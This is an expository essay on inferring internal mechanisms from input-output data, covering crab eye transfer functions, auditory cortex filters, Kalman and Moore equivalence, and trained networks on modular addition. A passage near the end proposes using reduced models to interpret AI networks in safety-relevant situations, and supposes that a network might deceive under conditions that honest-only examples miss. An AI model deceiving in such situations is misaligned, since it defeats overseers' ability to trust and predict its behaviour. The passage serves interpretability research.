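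The formula for G draws heavily on the earlier experiments. In dim light, an electrode inside the cell records separate small bumps of voltage. As the light gets brighter, the bumps become more frequent and smaller. The formula combines the delay before each bump, the variation in that delay, the bump's shape and the way bumps shrink in brighter light. Someone who had never seen the bumps would be unlikely to infer them from a smooth curve of gain against frequency.

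An investigator who tested only flicker at about 6 hertz would have concluded that neighbouring neurons excite one another, although they actually inhibit one another. The inhibition takes time to develop, and at that frequency it lags half a cycle behind the light. It then subtracts most when the light is dimmest and least when the light is brightest, which makes the response to flicker larger.

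### What could not be separated

Self-inhibition is a loop inside each cell, and Brodie and colleagues write that their input-output experiments gave no separate access to it. This is why they combined it with the impulse generator in E. If self-inhibition has strength κ and decays with time constant τ, then

E = 1 − [κ/(1 + κ)] / (1 + iωτ/(1 + κ))

G contains a factor for the cell's adaptation to light, 1 − R/(1 + iωtₐ), which has the same form as the self-inhibition factor in E. In one eye, the fitted factors were 1 − 0.5/(1 + iω·62.5 ms) for self-inhibition and 1 − 0.89/(1 + iω·20 ms) for adaptation. The numerator of the model's formula contains only the product of E and G, so exchanging the two processes would leave the numerator unchanged.

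Inhibition between neighbouring cells made it possible to distinguish self-inhibition from adaptation to light. Self-inhibition also weakens a cell's response to its neighbours, so E appears again in the denominator, but adaptation to light does not weaken this response. Responses to broad gratings, which involve many neighbours, could therefore distinguish the two processes. This argument requires already knowing that the eye has both processes and where each one acts. Brodie and colleagues add that their values for self-inhibition depend partly on the encoder model they chose.

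For slow flicker, the strengths of the two kinds of inhibition also could not be determined separately, because the response depends only on K/(1 + κ), where K is the total inhibition from the neighbours. In the fitted model K was 2.6 and κ was 1, which gives 1.3. An eye with K at 1.95 and κ at 0.5 would also give 1.3, and only faster flicker could distinguish the two eyes.

Variation in the bumps' delays and the duration of each bump both smooth out fast flicker. In practice the transfer function could not separate the two effects, so the physiologists took the ratio between the two time constants from recordings made with electrodes inside cells. Similarly, M combines several constants from different stages, since only their product affects the output.

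In the model, the impulse generator works like the tipping bucket, but without the leak. Its firing rate, averaged over many repetitions, is an exact copy of the voltage, so its transfer function is 1. Every ommatidium has an impulse generator, but it doesn't appear in the formula because it only multiplies it by 1.

Brodie and colleagues describe systems analysis as "indifferent to the nature of the processes" that link stimulus and response. They consider it reasonable to attribute part of a transfer function to a physiological process only after direct investigation has established that the process exists. The fit can then help test ideas about that process. For example, they could not fit the data if they merged adaptation and self-inhibition into one process or gave them similar time constants.

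The fitted values mostly agreed with direct measurements. The inhibition had a spatial width of 0.17 eye widths, compared with 0.22 in an earlier study. Many of the time constants were at most half the earlier values, which the physiologists attributed mainly to the warmer eyes in their experiments. The agreement on self-inhibition was weaker. Earlier estimates of its strength ranged from 1 to 6 and of its time constant from 0.25 to 1 second, while the two eyes in the 1978 paper gave strengths of 1.0 and 0.5 and a time constant of 0.125 seconds. The earlier ranges were wide enough to be easy to match, but the lower strength and the time constant still fell outside them.

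### A much worse fit in the auditory cortex

Keeping variations small does not make every sensory cell linear. Brodie also tried the method on a type of cell in the cat's retina that other researchers had suspected was linear. In preliminary experiments, linear calculations could not predict its responses accurately.

Linear fits to neurons in the auditory cortex usually start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. The fitted filter, which physiologists call a spectrotemporal receptive field, has a weight for each frequency at each recent moment. Its output is linear in the spectrogram but not in the sound wave, because calculating energy involves squaring.

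Physiologists recorded the voltage inside cells of the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats while playing natural sounds, including frog and whale calls, and the opening of Jimi Hendrix's "Purple Haze". A drug in the electrode stopped the cells from firing impulses, so a firing threshold in the recorded cell could not explain a poor fit. Linear filters fitted to the responses predicted an average of 11% of the response power (the variance of the response) for sounds left out of the fit, after correcting for noise. Even for the sounds used in fitting, the average was only 39%.

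Some cells produced nearly identical voltages each time they heard the same sound, and the filter still missed large swings in voltage, so erratic responses alone cannot explain the errors. Changes in the sound's average loudness did not explain them either, and putting a static nonlinearity after the filter improved the scores by 5% at most. The filters worked much better for some sounds than others, and consistently did well with a jaguar's mating call and badly with the sound of a bowhead whale.

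### Correcting the score for noise

A low score can mean that the model is wrong or that the neuron is noisy. If half of a neuron's response changes at random from one repetition to the next, no model can predict more than the other half from the stimulus. Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, developed a way to separate these two causes.

Their method requires playing the same sound N times. Averaging the N responses keeps the part that repeats, which they call the signal, and divides the power of independent noise by N. The power of the average response is therefore the signal power plus 1/N of the noise power, while a single response contains all of both. Solving these two equations gives

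signal power = (N × power of the average response − average power of one response) / (N − 1)

Suppose a neuron is recorded during 20 repeats of a sound. The individual responses have an average power of 10, and the averaged response has a power of 2.4. The signal power is then (20 × 2.4 − 10)/19 = 2, and the other 8 is noise. A model that predicts 0.8 units of power explains 8% of the power in a single response, but 40% of the power that any model could predict.

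Noise also affects the fit, because a filter fitted to noisy data captures some of the noise. It therefore scores too high on the training data and too low on new data, and the best possible linear filter should score between the two. Sahani and Linden found that the gap between the scores widened as recordings became noisier, so they plotted both scores against noise for many recordings and extended the trends back to zero noise. This extrapolation assumes that linear filters suit all the neurons about equally well.

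The physiologists applied the method to 92 recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and mice. The sounds were random chords made of 20-millisecond tone pulses. With noise removed, linear filters accounted for between 18% and 40% of the signal power. Both figures were close to 100% for simulated neurons that were linear except that their firing rates could not fall below zero, so the method itself did not cause the low scores in the real recordings.

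A static nonlinearity after the filter added only about 3 percentage points. This rules out any mechanism that amounts to one filter on the spectrogram followed by a fixed curve as an explanation for these responses, but gives little indication of which mechanism to consider instead. The correction treats all variation that doesn't repeat as noise, although Sahani and Linden acknowledge that some of it could come from meaningful changes in the animal's internal state.

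### Two filters for the same cell

If a filter described a fixed part of the cell, it should come out about the same whichever sounds the experimenter used. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) tested this in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised guinea pigs in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*. They played recorded guinea pig calls and synthetic "ripples", sounds whose energy rises and falls in waves across time and frequency. They matched the two sets for average loudness, overall frequency content and range of modulation, but the calls had more contrast.

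Forty-two of the 92 cells gave a usable filter for both kinds of sound. The researchers compared each cell's two filters using a correlation that is 1 when the filters have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.15. Only 13 of the cells had filters whose peaks each fell in a region where the other filter was also excitatory.

Limited data would make two estimates of the same filter differ somewhat, so Laudanski and colleagues simulated 42 linear cells that heard the same sounds and fired at similar rates. The two filters estimated for each simulated cell had an average correlation of 0.62. Limited data could therefore explain a drop in correlation from 1 to about 0.6, but not to 0.15.

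On average, the ripple filters peaked at the same frequencies that the cells preferred when they heard pure tones, and the call filters did not. But the call filters predicted responses to new calls with an average correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the ripple filters on new ripples. Both sets of predictions were poor compared with the consistency of the cells' responses, since averages from two halves of the repetitions had a correlation of about 0.55 for calls and 0.53 for ripples. Neither filter is likely to describe a physical part of the cell. The difference between the filters also doesn't show that the cells changed between the two kinds of sound, since a fixed nonlinear system could produce the same difference.

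### When nearby sounds change the gain

Williamson, Ahrens and colleagues (2016), in *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses*, fitted a model that allows one sound to change the effect of another. They used recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice and from the thalamus, which relays signals from lower auditory centres to the cortex. In simplified notation, the model is

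r(t) = c + Σ w(u, f) · s(t − u, f) · [1 + C(t − u, f)]

Here s is the sound energy at frequency f, u is how long ago it occurred, w is its weight and c is a constant. C is a second weighted sum, of the sound energy shortly before that moment and at nearby frequencies. If C is zero, the model is an ordinary linear filter. If C is −0.27, the gain in the square brackets is 0.73, which was the median gain in the cortex. A tone that would have raised the firing rate by 10 impulses per second then raises it by 7.3.

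The model multiplies pairs of inputs, so it is a restricted version of a second-order Volterra model. An unrestricted model would have needed almost 52,000 parameters, too many to estimate from the recordings. Williamson and colleagues needed only 1,046 because they used the same context weights around every point in the spectrogram.

They scored the models with Sahani and Linden's method. They also tested a quadratic model with a simplified second-order kernel. This model was less restricted than the context model and had more than four times as many parameters. The table gives the share of signal power that each model predicted, with noise extrapolated to zero.

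| Model | Cortex, new data | Cortex, training data | Thalamus, new data | Thalamus, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 31% | 51% | 48% | 68% |
| Context model | 37% | 79% | 52% | 83% |
| Quadratic model | 33% | 98% | 51% | 99% |

Williamson and colleagues take the midpoint of each model's scores on training data and new data, and report that context improves predictions in the cortex by 41%. Much of that improvement comes from the training data. On new data, the score rises from 31% to 37%, an improvement of about a fifth. The midpoint can also favour the wrong model. In the cortex, it is about 66% for the quadratic model and 58% for the context model, although the context model predicts new responses better. The quadratic model explains 98% of the signal in its training data but only 33% in new data, so it has mostly learned the details of one recording.

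The evidence for the context effect is stronger than one would infer from the scores. For one neuron, the researchers chose two points about an octave apart in the spectrogram. Sound energy close to either point changed the neuron's sensitivity at that point, but they found no significant effect on its sensitivity at the other. A single gain control for the whole neuron, or a curve applied after one filter, would have changed the sensitivity at both points together.

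Two patterns stood out across the recordings. A sound usually had less effect if another of similar frequency had come shortly before it, and more effect if it coincided with sounds at other frequencies, especially about half an octave away. When the researchers removed the weights for either pattern and refitted the rest of the model, its predictions became significantly worse.

These effects could also help explain the guinea pig results. In random chords, the influence of nearby sounds partly averages out. Animal calls have more structure, with certain frequencies regularly occurring together or in sequence. Williamson and colleagues therefore expect context to distort linear filters more for natural sounds, but they did not test this on calls.

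Their model describes how the gain changes but not which cells or synapses change it. They suggest that the suppression could come from a synapse weakening after repeated use, or from neurons somewhere along the pathway from the ear firing less as a sound continues. Direct inhibition of the recorded cell could produce similar input-output data, but recordings of electrical currents suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. In earlier experiments with pairs of tones, the first tone continued to suppress the response to the second after the inhibitory currents in the cell had ended.

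## Different mechanisms that give the same outputs

Two systems can have different parts and still return the same output for every input, so no black-box experiment can distinguish them. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which linear systems, and which finite-state machines, are equivalent in this way. Looser versions of the problem occur in models of vision, simulated crustacean nerve circuits and networks trained to do arithmetic.

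### What a linear system can hide

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked how much of a linear system an experimenter can recover from its impulse response. Kalman describes a system by its state, the least information about the past that is enough to predict how the past will affect the future. For a leaky bucket, the state is the depth of the water. The equations are

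dz/dt = Fz + Gu

y = Hz

Here u is the input, y the output and z the state. The matrix F describes how the state changes on its own, G how the input changes the state, and H how the output depends on the state.

Kalman proved that any linear system's state can be divided into four parts, according to whether the input can affect a part and whether that part affects the output. The impulse response depends only on the part that the input can affect and that affects the output, so even a perfect measurement of the response identifies only that part.

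One of Kalman's examples is a circuit with two parallel branches. One branch has a coil and a 1-ohm resistor, and the other has a capacitor and a 1-ohm resistor, with the coil and capacitor matched in size. When a constant 1 volt is applied, the coil at first blocks its branch, and a current of 1 ampere flows through the capacitor's. As the capacitor charges, its current falls and the coil's current rises by the same amount. The total stays at 1 ampere, so from outside the circuit behaves like a single 1-ohm resistor. Measurements like Cole's, which had suggested a coil that the squid's nerve fibre did not contain, would miss the coil in this circuit.

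If the coil is already carrying a current at the start, an extra current appears at the terminals and fades away, whatever voltage the experimenter applies. The impulse response doesn't include this extra current because it describes only a system that starts at rest.

Hidden parts can also be unstable. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, describes a system with four state variables, only one of which contributes to its transfer function, 1/(s + 1), where s stands for iω. This is the transfer function of an ordinary low-pass filter with a time constant of 1. In a similar example of Kalman's, the visible part settles after a disturbance, while a hidden variable that the input can affect grows about sevenfold per unit of time. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, attributed many inaccurate stability analyses to this limitation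 of transfer functions.

Even the visible part is identifiable only up to a change of internal coordinates. Take any invertible table T and replace F, G and H with TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹. The new system has different internal variables and the same impulse response. This can change the wiring completely. The two low-pass filters in series from the first section, with time constants of 10 milliseconds and 1 millisecond, have the transfer function on the left, with time in milliseconds:

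1/((1 + 10s)(1 + s)) = (10/9)/(1 + 10s) − (1/9)/(1 + s)

The right-hand side describes two filters in parallel, with the fast filter's output subtracted from the slow one's. This parallel pair gives the same outputs as the chain, so nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs alone. But disconnecting the fast filter would stop the chain from working, while the parallel pair would still produce a steady output, about 11% too high.

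### Machines with a finite number of states

Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear version of this problem. But a closely related result already existed for machines that move between a finite number of states, reading one symbol and outputting another at each step. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out such a machine. Whatever inputs the experimenter has tried, other machines would have given the same outputs so far and would behave differently later.

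A box has two buttons and a light that has stayed off through a million presses. The light may not be connected to anything, or the box may be a combination lock whose light comes on after one particular sequence of 30 presses. There are more than a billion possible sequences of that length, and a million presses contain at most a million of them.

The uncertainty disappears if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states. If two machines with n states each can produce different outputs when run from their starting states, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will show the difference. An experimenter who can reset the box can therefore try every sequence of length 2n − 1. For ten states and two buttons, that is 2¹⁹ (524,288) sequences. A trained network running on a real computer also has a finite number of states, but far too many for anyone to try this.

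Even an exhaustive test would recover only the simplest equivalent machine. Kalman quotes another of Moore's theorems, which applies to machines that can get from any state to any other. It says that among all the machines that no experiment could distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from how the states are named. The real machine might have several duplicate states where the simplest one has one. Kalman regarded the two theorems as the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings.

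### Weights that change without changing the output

In a deep linear network, which has several layers and no activation function, the outputs reveal only the product of the layers' weight tables. Here are two networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | h1 = x1 | h1 = x1 + x2 |
| Second hidden unit | h2 = x2 | h2 = x1 − x2 |
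| First output | 3h1 + h2 | 2h1 + h2 |
| Second output | h1 + 3h2 | 2h1 − h2 |

Written as tables of weights, with the second layer on the left, the products are

C: [3 1; 1 3] × [1 0; 0 1] = [3 1; 1 3]

D: [2 1; 2 −1] × [1 1; 1 −1] = [3 1; 1 3]

Both networks compute 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2 for every input. Network D has a unit that holds the sum of the inputs and network C doesn't, so the claim "the network computes the sum first" would be true only of D. Replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ gives the same outputs for any invertible matrix T, since (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) = W₂W₁. The outputs also don't show how many layers a network has.

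ReLUs between the layers remove most of this freedom because they are not additive, as seen in networks A and B. But one can still renumber the units without changing the output. One can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every z.

Because of this, the size of a single weight is a poor measure of how much a unit matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used the sizes of units' outgoing weights to estimate how many units a network relies on. They then repeated the estimate with each unit's outgoing weights multiplied by its average activity, a product that rescaling does not change.

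### Two ways to detect motion

Two models of how animals see motion provide a nonlinear example. The older one, which Werner Reichardt developed from work on insects, compares the light at two neighbouring points. Let A and B be the signals from the two points, and A′ and B′ be delayed copies. When something moves from the first point to the second, the delayed signal from the first arrives together with the direct signal from the second, so the product A′B is large. Motion the other way makes AB′ large. The detector subtracts one from the other:

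output = A′B − AB′

Later researchers elaborated the model by adding filters for space and time before the multiplication. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, started from filters that respond to patterns moving in one direction. Their model squares the outputs of pairs of filters and adds the squares, as the simulated complex cell in the second section did, to give a "motion energy" for each direction. In the same notation,

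rightward energy = (A′ + B)² + (A − B′)²

leftward energy = (A′ − B)² + (A + B′)²

The opponent version of the motion energy model subtracts leftward energy from rightward energy. The squared terms cancel, leaving 4(A′B − AB′), which is four times the Reichardt output. With matched filters, the two models give the same output for every input, apart from this constant factor, so fitting higher-order kernels to the final output would not distinguish them.

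The two models differ in the stages before the subtraction. If a light flashes at the first point only, B and B′ are zero, so both products in the Reichardt model are zero, while both motion energies equal A² + A′². A physiologist who could record from a cell at that stage would see a response to the flash if the motion energy model were correct, and none if the Reichardt model were.

Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992) showed that the basic energy stage is not equivalent to any stage of the Reichardt model, and used the difference to test direction-selective complex cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells behaved like the energy stage. The experiment worked because they recorded from the middle of the pathway, where the models' predictions differ. The result is strong evidence about those cells but doesn't show how a fly detects motion.

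### Twenty million stomach circuits

In living systems, outputs are usually similar rather than identical. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, studied the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire repeatedly in a fixed order to drive part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The researchers simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the properties of each cell and the strengths of the synapses between cells.

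About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired in the right order. The researchers then compared the timing of the rhythms with recordings from real lobsters, and about 450,000 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the natural range on every measure. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though the same synapse was weak in one and strong in another.

The rhythm rules out almost 98% of the candidate circuits. But the remaining circuits do not all cluster around one typical set of values, so an investigator couldn't pick one and treat its synapse strengths as a good estimate of the animal's. They also aren't equivalent in Kalman's sense, because their rhythms differ slightly and a different input or a change in temperature might distinguish them.

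### Clock and pizza

Trained networks offer a better test because researchers can check every intermediate value. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way. The networks learned to arrange the numbers around circles.

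Earlier researchers had found that a standard transformer appeared to add the two angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. This "clock" algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs. A transformer can do that through attention, the step that sets how much each input contributes.

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention and concluded that these used a different algorithm. The algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from which wedge of the disc, like a pizza slice, contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily.

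The pizza algorithm cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoints all fall at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. A network can overcome this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

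The two algorithms give the same answers but not the same scores. A network computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer c and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the scores from that circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the second cosine is 1, so the clock score is the same for every pair of inputs, while the pizza score falls as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the score depends entirely on the difference between the inputs, to 1, where it doesn't depend on the difference at all. The constant-attention network measured 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this contrast, but someone who saw the output probabilities could have detected it.

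McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described clock and pizza as two versions of one method. Until then, they had seemed to be two different algorithms for the same task. The shared method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several circles together single out one of them.

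Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the units that used the same circle and looked at the values entering their ReLUs. If the standard network had added the angles, these values would have formed a ring. In both networks, the values formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variance. The two designs also matched closely across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the clock circuit, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

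The difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, but it no longer looks like good evidence for two algorithms. The internal values are more direct evidence, and they support the later account. How different two mechanisms are also depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

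Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that in networks where the two numbers enter side by side instead of being added together first, the values form a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, which flattens into the pizza's disc. They count this as part of the same family. Sager and colleagues report that their networks, which also receive the numbers side by side, do not use the pizza computation. They also warn that variance explained is not enough on its own to distinguish clock from pizza.

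### When a hidden difference matters

Differences in mechanism that never affect the output don't always matter. A model with the wrong internal mechanism is good enough for predicting an intact system on the kinds of input it already receives. Some differences, such as the scale of a ReLU unit's weights, have almost no practical consequences.

But people also want to know what will happen when a system breaks or is modified. Kalman's circuit stops behaving like a resistor if either branch fails. Without the capacitor's branch, the current lags behind the voltage, as in any low-pass filter. Without the coil's branch, a steady voltage eventually produces no current. Likewise, if someone sets the second hidden unit to zero, network C's outputs become 3x1 and x1, while both of network D's become 2x1 + 2x2. Switching off that unit therefore removes the influence of x2 in C but not in D.

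Sager and colleagues found differences of this kind in trained networks. They taught networks with 256 units in each of two hidden layers to add numbers modulo 31. With ordinary training, the first layer relied on the equivalent of about 154 units, and about 84 units had almost no outgoing weight. They then changed the training so that every unit in that layer received an equally strong learning signal. The new networks used the same algorithm but spread it across the equivalent of about 254 units.

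Accuracy on new problems was 99.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with the modified version, so the outputs were close but not identical. The networks differed more when the researchers altered or retrained them, in ways nobody could have predicted from the small accuracy gap. The spread-out networks kept their accuracy better when units were deleted at random. The concentrated networks could lose more units to deliberate pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare units.

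Mechanisms that differ only on inputs nobody has tried pose a different problem, because their outputs are not always the same. The disconnected box and the combination lock give the same output only until someone enters the right sequence. Anyone who opened the box could tell which it was by checking for a wire to the light.

### Does a model that predicts also explain?

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a model has to describe the mechanism to explain anything. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that it does. They hold that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The correspondence can be partial, and a model can leave out detail.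 One of their examples is a standard model of cells in the visual system. The model subtracts a broad bell curve from a narrow one and predicts responses to spots of light well, but they regard it as only a description until someone connects the two curves to something in the tissue.

By this standard, the 128 gains and phases that physiologists measured in the horseshoe crab's eye only describe the eye's behaviour. The formula that Brodie and colleagues built from those measurements partly explains it, because separate experiments had tied most of the formula's factors to processes in the eye.

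*Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) defends explanations that leave out the details of the mechanism. One example is normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Many parts of the brain perform this computation, and the biological mechanisms seem to differ from place to place. Chirimuuta argues that one can explain why normalisation is so common by showing what it achieves, such as letting cells with a limited range of firing rates represent a much wider range of inputs. One can also use such an explanation to predict what would be different if the inputs or the task changed. Adding the details of one mechanism would make the explanation less general without improving it.

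I think the motion detectors show where each view is right.

The formula A′B − AB′ can help explain why an animal would benefit from comparing signals this way, but not how a cat's cortex detects motion, because two different mechanisms satisfy it equally well. Predicting what would happen if some of the cells died requires the kind of model that Kaplan and Craver ask for. An explanation based on usefulness also needs separate evidence that usefulness shaped the system, which a good fit to the outputs does not provide.

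In 2026, a neuroscientist made a related argument for using model reduction to interpret trained networks. It drew on detailed simulations of neurons in the rat's cortex, each with thousands of parameters. For the touch of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat, a much simpler model predicted a simulated neuron's spikes with 97% accuracy. The model weights each active synapse by its distance from the cell body and how recently it was active, adds up the results, subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, and passes the total through a curve. The same computation worked for seven simulated neurons with very different shapes and ion channels, although the exact weights varied.

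The proposal is to do the same for artificial networks. Researchers would choose a situation that matters for safety, such as one in which deception would benefit the model, and look for the fewest features that predict the network's behaviour there, instead of cataloguing every circuit. The neuroscientist acknowledges that the whisker model needs extra features when the rat moves its whiskers itself, and that some language model behaviour may have no simple description.

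A reduced model of this kind could be very useful for prediction, and it partly reflects the mechanism, since distance and timing are real properties of synapses. But because it worked for seven different neurons, its general form is little help in identifying which of them produced the data. The researchers could build it only because the simulation recorded when and where every synapse was active, far more information than someone who sees only a network's outputs would have. It would also be hard to collect examples of deception without already knowing when the network was deceiving anyone. If the examples came only from situations where the network behaved honestly, the reduced model could predict all of them and still miss the conditions under which the network would start to deceive.

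## What nonlinear responses reveal about internal structure

Outputs often reveal more about the parts of a nonlinear system than about those of a linear one. Two linear filters in series give the same output in either order, but swapping a filter with a squaring step usually changes the output. Researchers have used nonlinear responses to recover nearly all the weights of some small ReLU networks from their outputs alone.

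### Finding the order of a filter and a curve

Suppose a system contains a linear filter and a static nonlinearity, and an investigator wants to know which comes first. The filter doubles the current input, x0, and adds the previous input, x1. The nonlinearity is a curve that turns any value u into u + u². If the filter comes first, the output is

(2x0 + x1) + (2x0 + x1)² = 2x0 + x1 + 4x0² + 4x0x1 + x1²

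If the curve comes first, the output is

2(x0 + x0²) + (x1 + x1²) = 2x0 + x1 + 2x0² + x1²

When the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero, a linear fit gives weights of 2 and 1 for both systems. The remaining terms differ because only the filter-first system multiplies the current input by the previous one.

This difference appears in the second-order kernel, a table with a row and a column for each past moment. The weight on x0x1 is split equally between the two matching entries. The first-order kernel is the list of weights on single inputs. In the last row below, the system has another filter after the curve, and this filter adds the curve's current and previous outputs.

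| Order of parts | First-order kernel | Rows of the second-order kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, curve | 2, 1 | (4, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Curve, filter | 2, 1 | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Filter, curve, filter | 2, 3, 1 | (4, 2, 0), (2, 5, 2) and (0, 2, 1) |

If the filter has weights h(i) and comes first, the second-order kernel's entry for inputs i and j steps ago is h(i)·h(j) times a constant. The row for a given j is therefore the filter multiplied by h(j) and that constant. In the example, the row (4, 2) is twice the first-order kernel and the row (2, 1) equals it. Rows are also proportional to the filter for curves other than u + u², because the curve affects only the constant.

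If the curve comes first, each input passes through it before mixing with the others. The system never multiplies inputs from different moments, so the kernel is zero except along its diagonal. The values on the diagonal, here 2 and 1, are a copy of the filter. De Vlugt (2010), in *System Identification & Parameter Estimation*, teaches both tests to engineers who study the mechanics of the body.

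With filters on both sides, the rows are no longer copies of one another and the kernel spreads beyond its diagonal. But the rows add up to 6, 9 and 3, which is three times the first-order kernel. To see why, call the second filter's weights m(k). Up to constants that depend on the curve, the two kernels are

k₁(i) = Σₖ m(k) h(i − k)

k₂(i, j) = Σₖ m(k) h(i − k) h(j − k)

Summing k₂ over all j replaces h(j − k) with the total of the first filter's weights. That total is 3 in the example and doesn't depend on k, so it factors out of the sum over k and leaves 3·k₁(i).

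This test doesn't work if the first filter's weights add up to zero, as they do for a filter that responds only to changes. It also doesn't work for a purely symmetric curve such as u², because the first-order kernel is then zero, leaving nothing to compare the sums with.

### Why passing a test is not proof

A clear failure on a test rules a structure out if the measurements are good enough. Passing is weaker evidence, because the two simpler systems in the table also pass the sum test. Their rows add up to 6 and 3 and to 2 and 1.

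More complicated systems can also pass the slice test. Suppose the filter-first system also has a second branch, which computes x1³ − 3x1 from the previous input, x1. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, this branch's slope and second derivative both average zero, so it changes neither kernel. The system still passes the test, although it no longer consists of one filter and one curve. The conclusion in De Vlugt's slides, that a system with matching slices is a filter followed by a curve, is therefore too strong.

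Naka, Sakai and Ishii (1988) applied this reasoning to real cells in *Generation and Transformation of Second-Order Nonlinearity in Catfish Retina*. They shone a randomly flickering light on catfish retinas and recorded from amacrine cells, neurons in the inner retina that receive signals from bipolar cells. One kind, which they call type C, responds similarly to brightening and dimming. A linear model left about 90% of the variance of a type-C response unexplained, and adding the second-order kernel reduced this to 45%.

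The type-C kernel had two peaks on its diagonal and two valleys off it, together forming the corners of a square. A filter followed by squaring produces this pattern. Naka and colleagues took one slice of the kernel as the filter, squared its output, and obtained a kernel very similar to the measured one. The slice also resembled the impulse response of bipolar cells, which other experiments had measured directly.

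The kernels of the other kind of amacrine cell, type N, failed the slice test. Passing the type-C signal through another linear filter gave roughly the right shape, which suggested a curve between two filters. But Naka and colleagues tried several filters, and none reproduced a type-N kernel exactly.

They write that they "do not have any physiological evidence" that the filtering and squaring take place. The resemblance to bipolar cells is good evidence for where the filter might be, but there is no similar evidence for the squaring. Two groups of inputs, one active when the filter's output is positive and the other when it is negative, would together compute an absolute value instead. The second-order kernel would have the same shape, because any curve applied after the filter changes only the kernel's size. Since 45% of the variance is still unexplained, higher-order parts of the response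 could also contain details that the simple model lacks.

### Repeating a linear fit with different inputs

The slope fitted to section two's single ReLU changed when the mean of its input changed. That makes a single linear fit hard to interpret, but the way the fit changes with the input can provide information about internal structure. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals* (Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Schoukens and Vanbeylen, 2016) uses these changes to look for parallel branches and feedback loops.

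They track the poles and zeros of the fitted transfer function, which is one polynomial in s, or iω, divided by another. Zeros are the values of s that make the numerator zero, and poles are the values that make the denominator zero. Poles describe how quickly a disturbance dies away and whether the system oscillates as it does. The low-pass filter 1/(1 + 10s), with time in milliseconds, has a single pole at −0.1 and no zeros.

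In a single branch with a static nonlinearity between two linear filters, the linear fit is k·G₁·G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are the filters' transfer functions and k is the nonlinearity's average slope. A stronger input or a different offset changes k, which scales the whole transfer function without moving its poles or zeros.

Now put two branches side by side, with filters 1/(1 + 10s) and 1/(1 + s) and average slopes k₁ and k₂. Their fits add up to

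[k₁(1 + s) + k₂(1 + 10s)] / [(1 + 10s)(1 + s)]

The slopes appear only in the numerator, so the poles stay at −0.1 and −1 while the zero can move. The zero is at −0.18 when both slopes are 1, and it moves to −0.25 if a change of input halves k₂.

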